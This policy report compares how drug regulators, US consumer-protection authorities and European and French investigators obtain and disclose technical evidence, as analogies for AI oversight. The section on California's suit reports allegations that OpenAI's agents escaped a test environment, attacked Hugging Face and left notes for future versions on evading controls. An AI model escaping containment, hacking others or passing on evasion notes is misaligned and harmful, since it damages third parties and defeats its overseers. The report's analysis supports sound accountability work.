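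In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs that the agency had later approved, and most were already public in the approval files (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The bigger change came in September, when the FDA posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly after sending them.

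The FDA's legal authority to publish rejection letters was unclear, as CSPI noted. The agency had earlier said that publication would require a change in its regulations, because a rejection letter reveals that an application exists, but it had not made that change. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued at an industry conference in June 2026 that publication broke the agency's own rules and could hinder its discussions with companies. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported the talk in *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*.

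By then the programme had stopped. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer, petitioned the FDA to stop publication immediately. The petition said the policy "contravenes decades of agency practice with no adequate explanation" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The FDA paused its releases without announcing it, and confirmed the pause only in July. Days later it posted 14 more letters. It also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

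On November 12, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported signs that the FDA had again stopped publishing its rejection letters. Any pause was short or had exceptions. The FDA rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on November 13 and a muscular dystrophy treatment from Capricor a week later, and Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, found both letters on the agency's website by December 2.

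Redaction also limits what readers learn. PharmaVoice reported that most of the 14 letters from July concerned manufacturing quality and that the FDA had blacked out whole sections of some of them. The letter about Galderma's rival to Botox contained less information than the company's own press release. For a manufacturing problem, publishing the letter may add almost nothing to what the company has already admitted.

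Other letters corrected the public record. The Swedish company Ascelia Pharma had said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documents on its contrast agent for liver scans. Ascelia had trained three new readers after a first set of radiologists failed to find the agent superior, and the letter showed that the FDA thought knowledge of the first results might have biased the training. Ascelia then published a fuller account and disputed the criticism, saying that the new readers had not known the earlier results.

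### Has disclosure harmed drug companies?

Companies mainly fear that rivals will benefit from their work without paying for it. A competitor could learn from a failed trial which dose to avoid, or use a detailed report to support its own application in another country. During an earlier debate over FDA disclosure, AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, told MedCity News that revealing even the existence of an application could expose important intellectual property. The FDA denied that its proposals would put companies at a competitive disadvantage.

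The companies are right that disclosure can help competitors. The FDA expects its planned rule to help later applicants avoid the mistakes described in the letters, and some of those applicants will be competitors. But the same knowledge also spares patients from joining trials that repeat a known failure, and the law limits how rivals can use it. For some years after approval, US and EU regulators may not rely on one company's trial data to approve another company's copy. The EMA's terms of use also forbid using its published reports to support an application. The companies have a stronger case in countries without such protection, where the EMA's terms are hard to enforce.

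In January 2020 the EU Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical trial reports are confidential as a whole. PTC Therapeutics had argued for that presumption to stop the EMA from releasing a trial report on ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The court held that a company must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical.

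The American legal scholars Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski proposed a narrower form of release in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021). They argued that the FDA already has the legal power to share confidential trial data with researchers, and that it could make them sign agreements that bar commercial use. Rivals could then not simply download the data, but readers who did not qualify for access would still have to trust the researchers who did.

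Companies also warn that outsiders will misread raw data and frighten patients away from a good drug. This can happen, since an analyst who tests enough outcomes will eventually find an alarming one by chance. That risk is a reason to publish the protocol with the data, so that others can see which analyses the company planned in advance. Turner and colleagues found that the companies' own articles had misled readers about 11 trials, and readers could not correct them without the FDA's files. Ascelia answered the FDA without difficulty once the letter was public.

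There is little evidence that publication has harmed companies. The Covington petition argued that it can cause "competitive harm", according to Fierce Biotech, but that is a prediction. Galderma's shares fell by nearly 6% after the company itself announced its July 2026 rejection, so the loss reflects the rejection itself. Some companies have adapted. Disc Medicine published its letter when it announced its rejection in February 2026, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to be part of the new standard, as BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reported. Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the letter.

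It is harder to judge whether disclosure deters applications. The FDA has published letters on unapproved drugs for only 15 months, with interruptions, and drugs take years to develop, so a project abandoned in 2026 because of the policy would not affect the number of applications for some time. In Europe, companies have kept applying since the EMA began publishing clinical reports in 2016. That is weak evidence about marginal projects, but it counts against the idea that publication would drive companies out of a large market.

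Another complaint is that the benefits go to the wrong people. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* cited experts who questioned whether informing investors is the FDA's job. Investors probably do read the letters first, but Lurie and colleagues' study found that companies had omitted deaths, among other facts, and deaths matter more to patients than to shareholders.

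### How drug regulators share secrets

Regulators can share findings with each other without publishing them. The FDA and its European counterparts have exchanged confidential information since 2003 under written commitments to protect what they receive. Their specialists hold regular calls about areas such as cancer drugs, children's medicines and safety monitoring, and can discuss an application while both sides are still reviewing it.

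Trade secrets were harder to share than other commercial information. A 2012 US law allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with certain foreign regulators, and a new commitment in 2017 let EU authorities receive complete inspection reports. The FDA and EU authorities can now rely on many of each other's factory inspections.

Regulators can review the evidence on a drug and still disagree. The European Commission allowed PTC to sell ataluren in 2014 on condition that it produce more data. The FDA turned the drug down in 2017, and in 2025 the Commission declined to renew its permission. In Canada, PTC applied twice and withdrew both times, and *New drug submissions in Canada* found no public information about why it withdrew the second application. Canadian officials could have learned through confidential exchange what regulators elsewhere thought of the drug, but that exchange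 would not have informed Canadian families whose children had the disease it was meant to treat.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Sertraline is the same compound that the FDA approved in 1991, so a trial from 1990 that came to light 20 years later could still change how doctors prescribe it. AI developers replace their models within months, and can alter a model's behaviour between releases by changing its instructions, tools or safeguards, so an evaluation of one version may not hold for the next. Delayed publication preserved most of the value of the antidepressant files, but it could destroy much of the value of a finding about a frontier model.

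Some AI safety test results could also help people do harm if published, which drug trial results seldom do. A report that sertraline works less well than doctors thought is not dangerous, although some drug files do contain sensitive manufacturing details. The tiny share of pages the EMA redacted is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model evaluation a government could safely release, though it may be a fair guide for evaluations of, say, accuracy or discrimination.

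Drug regulators also have more power over the companies. Nobody can legally sell a new medicine in the US without the FDA's approval, so a company that dislikes disclosure must accept it or give up the market, while an AI developer can leave voluntary testing. When the FDA invited drug companies in 2018 to volunteer their trial reports for publication, only one took part.

Finally, Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the FDA had a list of all of them, with a main outcome fixed in advance for each. Most AI evaluations have no such register or fixed outcome. If a developer runs 50 safety tests and publishes 30, outsiders have no register to check for the other 20, and different testers can get different results from the same model depending on how hard they try. The antidepressant study is good evidence that a selective public record can badly mislead experts,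 but it can't be used to estimate how inaccurate the public record on AI models is. Researchers would need to create a register before they could repeat the study for AI.

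## Attorneys general and the FTC: hired experts in company investigations

The main consumer-protection authorities in the US are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers. Both enforce laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike the maker of a new medicine, an AI company can release a chatbot without their approval, so an authority that suspects a problem starts with little more than public information and has to demand the rest.

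Attorneys general can apply these laws to AI even in states with no AI statute, according to the National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026). Investigators are likely to compare a company's public claims with what its engineers and internal tests showed, according to the article. Sometimes an email is enough to contradict a claim, for example if a manager wrote that a product advertised as safe had failed its safety tests. Investigators are more likely to need an expert when the records don't establish how the system behaves, as in the Trivago case.

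### From a demand to an outcome

Most investigations begin privately. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers or testimony. Attorneys general have similar powers, and often call their demands subpoenas. If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, but the petition normally goes on the public record, which gives the company a reason to negotiate privately instead.

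The FTC Act exempts material obtained this way from public-records requests. The agency generally needs the company's consent to show the material to outsiders, but it can use it in a case, give it to Congress, and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. Each state has its own rules.

Lawyers for either side can hire two kinds of expert. A consulting expert advises them privately, and under federal court rules the other side can obtain that expert's opinions only in exceptional circumstances. A testifying expert must write a report that sets out each opinion, the reasons for it and the data behind it, and then answer the other side's questions. Each side chooses its own experts of both kinds, whereas in France the judicial authorities can appoint one.

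These rules can keep a sound technical result secret permanently. If a consultant tests a chatbot for an attorney general and finds no fault, or finds one that the lawyers decide not to pursue, nobody has to publish the result. Companies can shield their own tests similarly. The National Law Review article advises AI companies to commission a "privileged" risk assessment, which usually means that lawyers direct the work so the company can try to keep it from investigators. Two teams could therefore examine the same model without the public learning what either found.

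What the public learns depends mostly on how the investigation ends. The FTC occasionally publishes a letter when it closes an investigation. In October 2010, for example, it ended an inquiry into Google's collection of data from home Wi-Fi networks with a short letter that relied on Google's assurances and contained no technical analysis. Most closures produce no public document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators cleared the product, lacked proof or ran out of staff.

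A settlement normally discloses the authority's allegations and the company's new duties but seldom the expert's analysis, and the company usually admits nothing. A lawsuit makes technical allegations public when the authority files its complaint, unless parts are sealed. The evidence comes later, often under a protective order like the one that covered Toyota's code, and much of it never becomes public if the parties settle. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

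### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI

The largest known state investigation of an AI developer became public through a leak. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a multistate inquiry. *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026) relied on an unnamed source because the states had announced nothing. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details the next day, and none had replied when *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported the subpoena.

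It is uncertain how many states are investigating OpenAI, or which ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) gives a count, but the Associated Press wrote only of "several states", and OpenAI declined to name them. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, according to a New York Times report cited in the ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

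New York's subpoena sought records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of consumer and health data, and its treatment of children and older people. It also covered deep learning models and "model sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). The Next Web reported that the request also covered internal policies on pre-release safety testing.

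The June reports describe a demand for documents. They do not mention any outside technical expert, or the access to the models that Casper and colleagues would want for a rigorous audit. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

More is known about the broader technical help that attorneys general have arranged. In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah launched a task force to identify problems with AI and develop basic safeguards, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. OpenAI's chief strategy officer welcomed it in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025). The public can attend its subcommittee meetings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders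 Launch National Task Force* (2025). Such a group can teach lawyers how chatbots work, but it would be a poor choice to examine one of its partners. Nine months after the launch, Utah's attorney general signed a letter threatening OpenAI with action.

New York has since begun to build its own expertise. On November 17, 2026, it announced an AI safety and enforcement unit that will provide technical expertise to investigations across the attorney general's office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. From January 2027, the unit will also enforce a state law that requires developers of certain advanced models to disclose their safety practices and report serious safety concerns, so New York will receive some information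 without first opening an investigation.

By early December 2026 the coalition had announced no closure, settlement or lawsuit, but individual states had sued. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before news of the joint investigation broke, and treated ChatGPT as a defective product. In mid-October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on the same day, bringing the number of states suing OpenAI to at least eight. They accused the company of harming children and misleading adults about safety, and also cited its agents' hacking of other companies. Fortune did not link these suits to New York's subpoena, so they cannot be counted as results of the subpoena.

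California acted on its own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

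The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* immediately put technical claims on the public record. It describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of coordinated agents, and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. California makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims the state has yet to prove. Other companies that test hacking agents can still learn from the allegations to look for small escapes before a large one.

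### What states share, and with whom

States often investigate a company together to avoid duplicating work. One attorney general coordinates, sends a single subpoena and pools the evidence for the others, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal newsletter. A small state can then join a case it could not afford to investigate alone.

The states usually protect this exchange with a common-interest agreement. Lawyers who show a confidential analysis to outsiders risk losing the right to withhold it from their opponent, but courts make an exception for parties that share a legal interest and agree to keep the material confidential. If New York's lawyers commissioned a consultant's memo on a chatbot, they could share it with Colorado and still withhold it from the company. The states need separate permission to share the company's own documents,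 which may come from state law or from confidentiality terms negotiated with the company. The states also typically promise to warn each other of public-records requests for the material.

A state outside the group has no right to any of this. It can ask to join on the same terms, issue its own subpoena, or wait for a public filing. If it investigates alone, it may have to pay for an analysis that another state already holds, and the company must answer similar questions twice.

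The states' response to the Hugging Face attack shows how much an attorney general can learn without privileged access. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in a letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026). They based their account on press reports, OpenAI's own statement and Hugging Face's technical timeline, which recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent. From these sources they listed eleven categories of records for OpenAI to preserve, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. It is not known whether any of the fifteen belonged to the group behind the June subpoena.

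Alabama, one of the fifteen, then opened its own investigation. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24 and posted it online. Other states could copy Alabama's questions, although OpenAI's answers had to stay confidential.

The attorneys general could write such a detailed letter largely because the victim had published its own analysis. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice in private conversations, there is no comparable public timeline, so a state investigating it would depend much more on what the company hands over.

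### The auditor's reports on Facebook

A settlement can require years of outside checks on a company, and those checks also produce technical findings. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Under the settlement, which became final in August 2012, Facebook had to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, with the FTC's approval.

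PwC's assessment for February 2013 to February 2015 concluded that the programme was working effectively. That period included the months in 2014 when an app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Most of them had never used the app but were friends of people who had. Facebook learned in December 2015 that the data had been passed on. PwC's next assessment covered the period to February 2017, which included that discovery, and again found the programme effective. The public learned the scale of the episode only in 2018.

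The results were favourable partly because of how the assessments were designed. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments were weaker than the word "audit" suggests, because the assessor could rely on statements by the company's management. An assessor who checks whether a company follows its own list of controls can give it a good result even if the list omits the main danger. Until 2015, Facebook's rules let an app collect data about its users' friends, so much of the collection took place through a feature Facebook had deliberately offered.

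The FTC released the assessments only with heavy redactions, which hid at least one important warning. Although PwC judged the programme effective overall in 2013, it found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to its users' data were following its rules. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that the public version omitted this finding, which had become known through a letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden. Anyone who had seen the warning in 2013 could have asked whether Facebook monitored app developers any better, a year before the Cambridge Analytica data was collected.

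Publication would have let outside specialists see how little PwC had tested, but it would not have fixed the assessments, since PwC apparently did not identify the danger from apps in time. The FTC received PwC's 2013 findings and did not prevent what followed, so a confidential report is also of limited use if the authority holding it does not act.

In July 2019 the FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty. A court approved the settlement in April 2020. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The assessor reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors, and the FTC can have the assessor removed. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. Its chief executive must also certify compliance and risks personal penalties for a false statement.

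In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor, working under the stricter terms, had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC considered them serious enough to propose tighter restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, which disputed the FTC's case. PwC's conclusions had been more favourable, which suggests that an assessor's duty to test for itself matters a great deal, but the comparison is rough because a different firm was examining a larger programme. The 2019 settlement did not require Meta to publish the assessments. The public learned of the weaknesses because the FTC wanted to change the order and had to explain why.

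### Published targets for Meta's housing advertisements

The US Justice Department took a more open approach when it settled a case over Meta's housing advertisements in June 2022. It had accused the company of breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly through the algorithm that decides which users see an advertisement. Even if an advertiser chose a balanced audience, the algorithm could show the advertisement mostly to men or mostly to white users. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to reduce such differences.

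The Variance Reduction System compares the users who were eligible to see an advertisement with those to whom Meta showed it. If half of the eligible users are women but women receive 65% of the views, the variance for sex is 15 percentage points. The system then changes how the advertisement competes in Meta's internal auction to bring later views closer to the mix of eligible users. Meta does not ask American users their race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes.

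In January 2023 the Justice Department published targets that Meta had to meet by the end of that year for the vast majority of housing advertisements.

| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Share of advertisements that had to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

Meta could therefore exceed the limit for sex in about one advertisement in twelve and the limit for race in nearly one in five. The consulting firm Guidehouse independently reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed for the review, and a federal court could settle disputes over access. The agreement ran until June 2026.

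Meta appears to have met the targets. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, outside researchers Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements as ordinary customers and measured who saw them. They found that the system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

The researchers thought the targets were flawed. Meta had to balance the number of views, so it could improve its score by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. It could also reduce a difference by showing the advertisement to fewer men rather than to more women. Because the targets did not cover every advertisement, Meta could meet them by applying the system mainly to small advertisers. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers.

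Outsiders could not have criticised PwC's work in such detail from the redacted assessments. The housing settlement gave researchers a definition and a number to test without Meta releasing its code or its users' data. Privacy programmes and chatbot safety are harder to reduce to a few numbers. But some harms states allege against OpenAI can be measured, such as how often a chatbot encourages suicide when a user mentions it. A settlement could set a public limit for that rate and have an independent reviewer test the chatbot with conversations kept secret from the company, so that it could not train its model to pass.

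## X's recommendation algorithm: court experts, Commission staff and outside researchers

Researchers could test Meta's housing system because the settlement set a public target. No such target exists for the recommendation algorithm of X, formerly Twitter, which selects the posts in each user's "For You" timeline. French criminal investigators, the European Commission and academics have each tried to find out how the algorithm works, under different rules on what they may demand and publish.

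### The Paris investigation

In January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from a senior official at a French public institution, the other from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Emmanuel Macron's party. He complained of "reduced diversity of voices and options" and of Elon Musk's "personal interventions" since Musk bought the network in 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Musk's X calls French foreign interference probe 'politically motivated'* (2025).

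The prosecutors had outside help from an early stage. When the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) passed the case to the national gendarmerie that July, it said it had drawn on its own checks, contributions from French researchers and material from public institutions, but it didn't name the researchers or institutions. In a separate investigation of TikTok, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) asked for analyses from the media regulator Arcom and from Viginum, the state agency that tracks foreign interference online.

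The prosecutors suspected X of fraudulently extracting data and of altering the operation of a data-processing system, both as part of an organised group. These offences come from France's computer-crime laws and carry up to ten years in prison. To prove the second offence against the system's owner, investigators would probably need to show what changed, when, and on whose orders, and they could not learn all of that by looking at timelines.

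On July 19, 2025, the prosecutors asked X for its algorithm. They wanted to examine issues "brought to light by the initial investigations and expert reports", according to China Daily, which cited Politico. X said the authorities also wanted "real-time data about all user posts" for several experts to analyse (Kaur, 2025, *Musk's X denies French allegations of fraudulent data extraction, algorithm abuse*). But the prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel that would give investigators confidential access (ThePrint, *X says it won't cooperate with 'politically motivated' French probe*). X refused, called the investigation politically motivated, and said it had a legal right not to comply.

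The case then grew to include Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre dates the first extension to November 2025, over posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust, and the second to January 2026, over sexual deepfakes. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors. These allegations are easier to investigate without X's help than the original one, because the posts and images were public.

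On February 3, 2026, gendarmes searched X's French offices in the presence of Europol, the EU's police agency. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on April 20, and called employees as witnesses that week. Musk and Yaccarino did not appear. Searching a national office is more likely to turn up emails than the live settings of a system run from the US, and prosecutors have not announced any technical finding from this search.

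Investigating judges took over the case in May. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, the stage at which French judges notify suspects of the accusations against them. If the suspects fail to appear again, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect as formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The nine listed offences still include the suspected tampering with the algorithm. At the end of August, in a book about to be published, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

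### What secrecy means for an academic in a French case

Article 11 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure requires everyone who contributes to a criminal investigation to keep it secret, including an academic who analyses data for the investigators. A breach can bring three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The prosecutor may release objective facts about a case, for example to correct a false report, but may not comment on the strength of the evidence.

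An academic in this position can't publish the analysis, present it to colleagues or reuse X's confidential data in other research. Even a paper based only on public posts could cause trouble if it hinted at what the investigators knew. The expert normally explains the report in open court if the case reaches trial, but if the judges drop the case, the report may stay in the file permanently.

Prosecutors can speak more freely than court experts. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Brousse's book describes her struggle with Musk, even though the investigation is still open. A court expert who wrote a similar book would take a serious legal risk.

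X also has more freedom to speak, because Article 11 does not bind suspects or victims. X named the supposed experts, and any of them who were working on the case could not have replied in detail.

The move to investigating judges gives both sides better means to challenge an expert. Lawyers for a person under formal investigation can read the file, ask the judge to put extra questions to the expert or add a second expert, and request another analysis if they dispute the first. They may also show an expert's report to outsiders for the purposes of the defence. Victims who join the case as civil parties have similar rights. The child-protection association e-Enfance (2026) joined in June, so its lawyers may be able to read the file before X's lawyers can.

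### Were the experts neutral?

X said the prosecutors wanted David Chavalarias, a mathematician who directs the Paris Complex Systems Institute, and Maziyar Panahi, who leads the institute's AI platform, to analyse its data. It accused both men of "open hostility" towards the company. Euronews' *Elon Musk's X says French probe into algorithm is politically motivated* (2025) reported that X complained Chavalarias ran a campaign encouraging users to leave the network. The campaign, HelloQuitteX, helped people move their presence on X to other platforms. Courthouse News linked both men to it.

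Panahi denied any part in the investigation. He told Reuters that his name had come up "by mistake", because of earlier research with Chavalarias, and that none of that research had any hostile intent towards X. X stood by its statement. Chavalarias did not answer Reuters' request for comment. The prosecutors' public statements never named either man, so whether either served as an expert remains unconfirmed.

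HelloQuitteX was already controversial in France. In January 2025 a deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked the government whether it would end the "propaganda" in publicly funded research, to applause from the far-right National Rally and its allies. Chavalarias has stated his views openly. In *Réseaux sociaux utilisateurs sous influence* (2026), published by the French human rights league (LDH), he argued that the way social networks sort information amplifies parts of the public debate that are hostile to democracy.

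X's objection to Chavalarias is reasonable. Someone who has publicly urged people to leave a platform may find it hard to report that the platform did nothing wrong, and secrecy worsens the problem because other scientists can't check the work. Judge Selna had a similar concern about rivals' employees in the Toyota litigation. Their conflict was commercial, whereas X alleged a political one, but either could affect how an expert interprets ambiguous code.

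There is also a good case for letting a critic take part. Outsiders who know X's algorithm well have often learned about it by looking for harm, so a rule against critics would let a company disqualify many of the best-informed specialists. Holding an opinion about a company is different from being paid by its competitor. An expert's report does not decide the case, and French judges can appoint a second expert to test it.

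On balance, Chavalarias's campaign is a good reason not to make him the only analyst, but it does little to justify X withholding the algorithm from everyone. The prosecutors could have answered the objection by pairing him with a specialist who had taken no public position on X. Google's Technical Committee gives the company more say than that, since Google chooses one of its five members.

### The Commission's own specialists

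The European Commission has been investigating X since December 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, fundamental rights and public health, among other things. It explicitly covers risks from the design of recommendation algorithms.

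Unlike the Paris prosecutors, the Commission has its own specialists. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which opened in Seville in 2023, is part of the Commission's scientific service. Its staff test platforms' algorithms, study the documents companies submit and help with inspections. The Commission can also appoint independent outside experts and auditors, and it can order a platform to explain its databases and algorithms and give access to them. It has separate powers over AI models under the EU AI Act.

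In January 2025, days after the complaints reached Paris, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation algorithm and any recent changes to it. The Commission also ordered X to keep documents about later changes until the end of the year. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Grok and extended the older case to cover X's plan to base its recommendations on Grok.

Article 84 of the DSA binds the Commission's officials and any experts it appoints to professional secrecy. They may not disclose confidential information they acquire under the law, such as a company's trade secrets. This duty is narrower than French investigative secrecy, which covers the whole procedure. The Commission must also publish the main content of its decisions, but it removes confidential details first and does not normally release the evidence. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision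 Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes a general presumption against disclosing what the Commission collects.

### How the decision on X became public

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for three breaches, none of which concerned how X ranks posts. It found that the paid blue checkmark deceived users, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X had failed to give researchers the data access the law requires (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

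The reasons for the fine became public when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the 183-page decision and posted it online on January 28, 2026, according to MLex's *Reasons for EU's €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026). The committee presented it as a secret censorship decision. A Commission spokesperson, asked why the Commission had not published the text itself, said it first had to protect companies' rights and third parties' confidential information (Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*).

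The committee's copy was not quite complete, and Marsh and Seiling (2026) called it "inconsistently redacted" in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The Commission released its own 181-page version months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*.

The committee wanted to discredit the Commission, but its early release of the decision gave readers the means to judge both of them. Within about two weeks, specialists had used the text to explain how the Commission builds its cases and what it expects platforms to give researchers. Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 Million X Decision* compared the text with the committee's accusations of censorship. MLex's *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules* reported that the decision also contained rare information about the data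 room in which the Commission lets a company's representatives inspect evidence. X has appealed against the fine, and in September 2026 the US government asked to intervene in support of X, according to CP24's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026).

### Researchers who must publish

The DSA also gives outside academics access to confidential data, on terms nearly opposite to those of a French investigation. To qualify as a vetted researcher, an academic must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. The academic must also commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

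Researchers apply to a national regulator, normally Ireland's in the case of X. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if granting it would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security. Vetted researchers may therefore have to keep the data confidential even though they must publish what they learn from it. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025.

It is unclear whether such a request could cover source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, note that the law neither mentions nor excludes code. In November 2026 they published an audit showing what a researcher would gain from requesting the code. They did not need vetted status, because X had voluntarily released much of its recommendation code in 2023 and updated it in September 2025.

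### Auditing 615,000 lines of code

Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code, and that one did not examine a recommendation algorithm.

X's release contained about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in order, so the researchers started with the code that assembles the timeline and worked backwards. For each part, they checked that the current timeline used it and then traced where its inputs came from. They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something X had not released. They also sorted the code into four classes by how much an outsider can see.

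| Class | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II | The logic but not the live settings | The weights given to likes, replies and other engagement | 3 |
| III | The call to a hidden service and what it returns | The model that predicts engagement | 6 |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into timelines | 4 |

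For example, suppose that a paying user replies to a post and X considers showing the reply to someone who does not follow that user. A hidden model predicts the probability *p* of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and reduces the total by a quarter because the viewer does not follow the author and by another quarter because the post is a reply:

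score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …).

An outsider can calculate that the two reductions leave 56.25% of the original score. But X has not released the model that supplies the probabilities, and all 30 weights in the released code default to zero. Those defaults would make the sum zero for every post, so the live system must use other values. X had disclosed some weights in 2023, including one that made a reply count 27 times as much as a like.

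Some of the results are directly relevant to Bothorel's complaint. The 2025 code can use Grok to label each post's political leaning, including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can also count how many posts of each kind a user has seen. This is off by default, but outsiders can't tell whether X has turned it on or what other services do with the counts.

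The audit also traced the advantage X gave to paying users. In 2023 the code multiplied their scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not. Those boosts no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the hidden ranking model still receives the author's paid status, so it could favour paying users as much as before or not at all.

Grok makes the algorithm harder to audit. It can label posts as spam or low quality, but the release contains neither its instructions nor definitions of the labels. Even if X released both, an auditor who reran Grok on the same post might get a different label, so X would also have to provide its stored labels.

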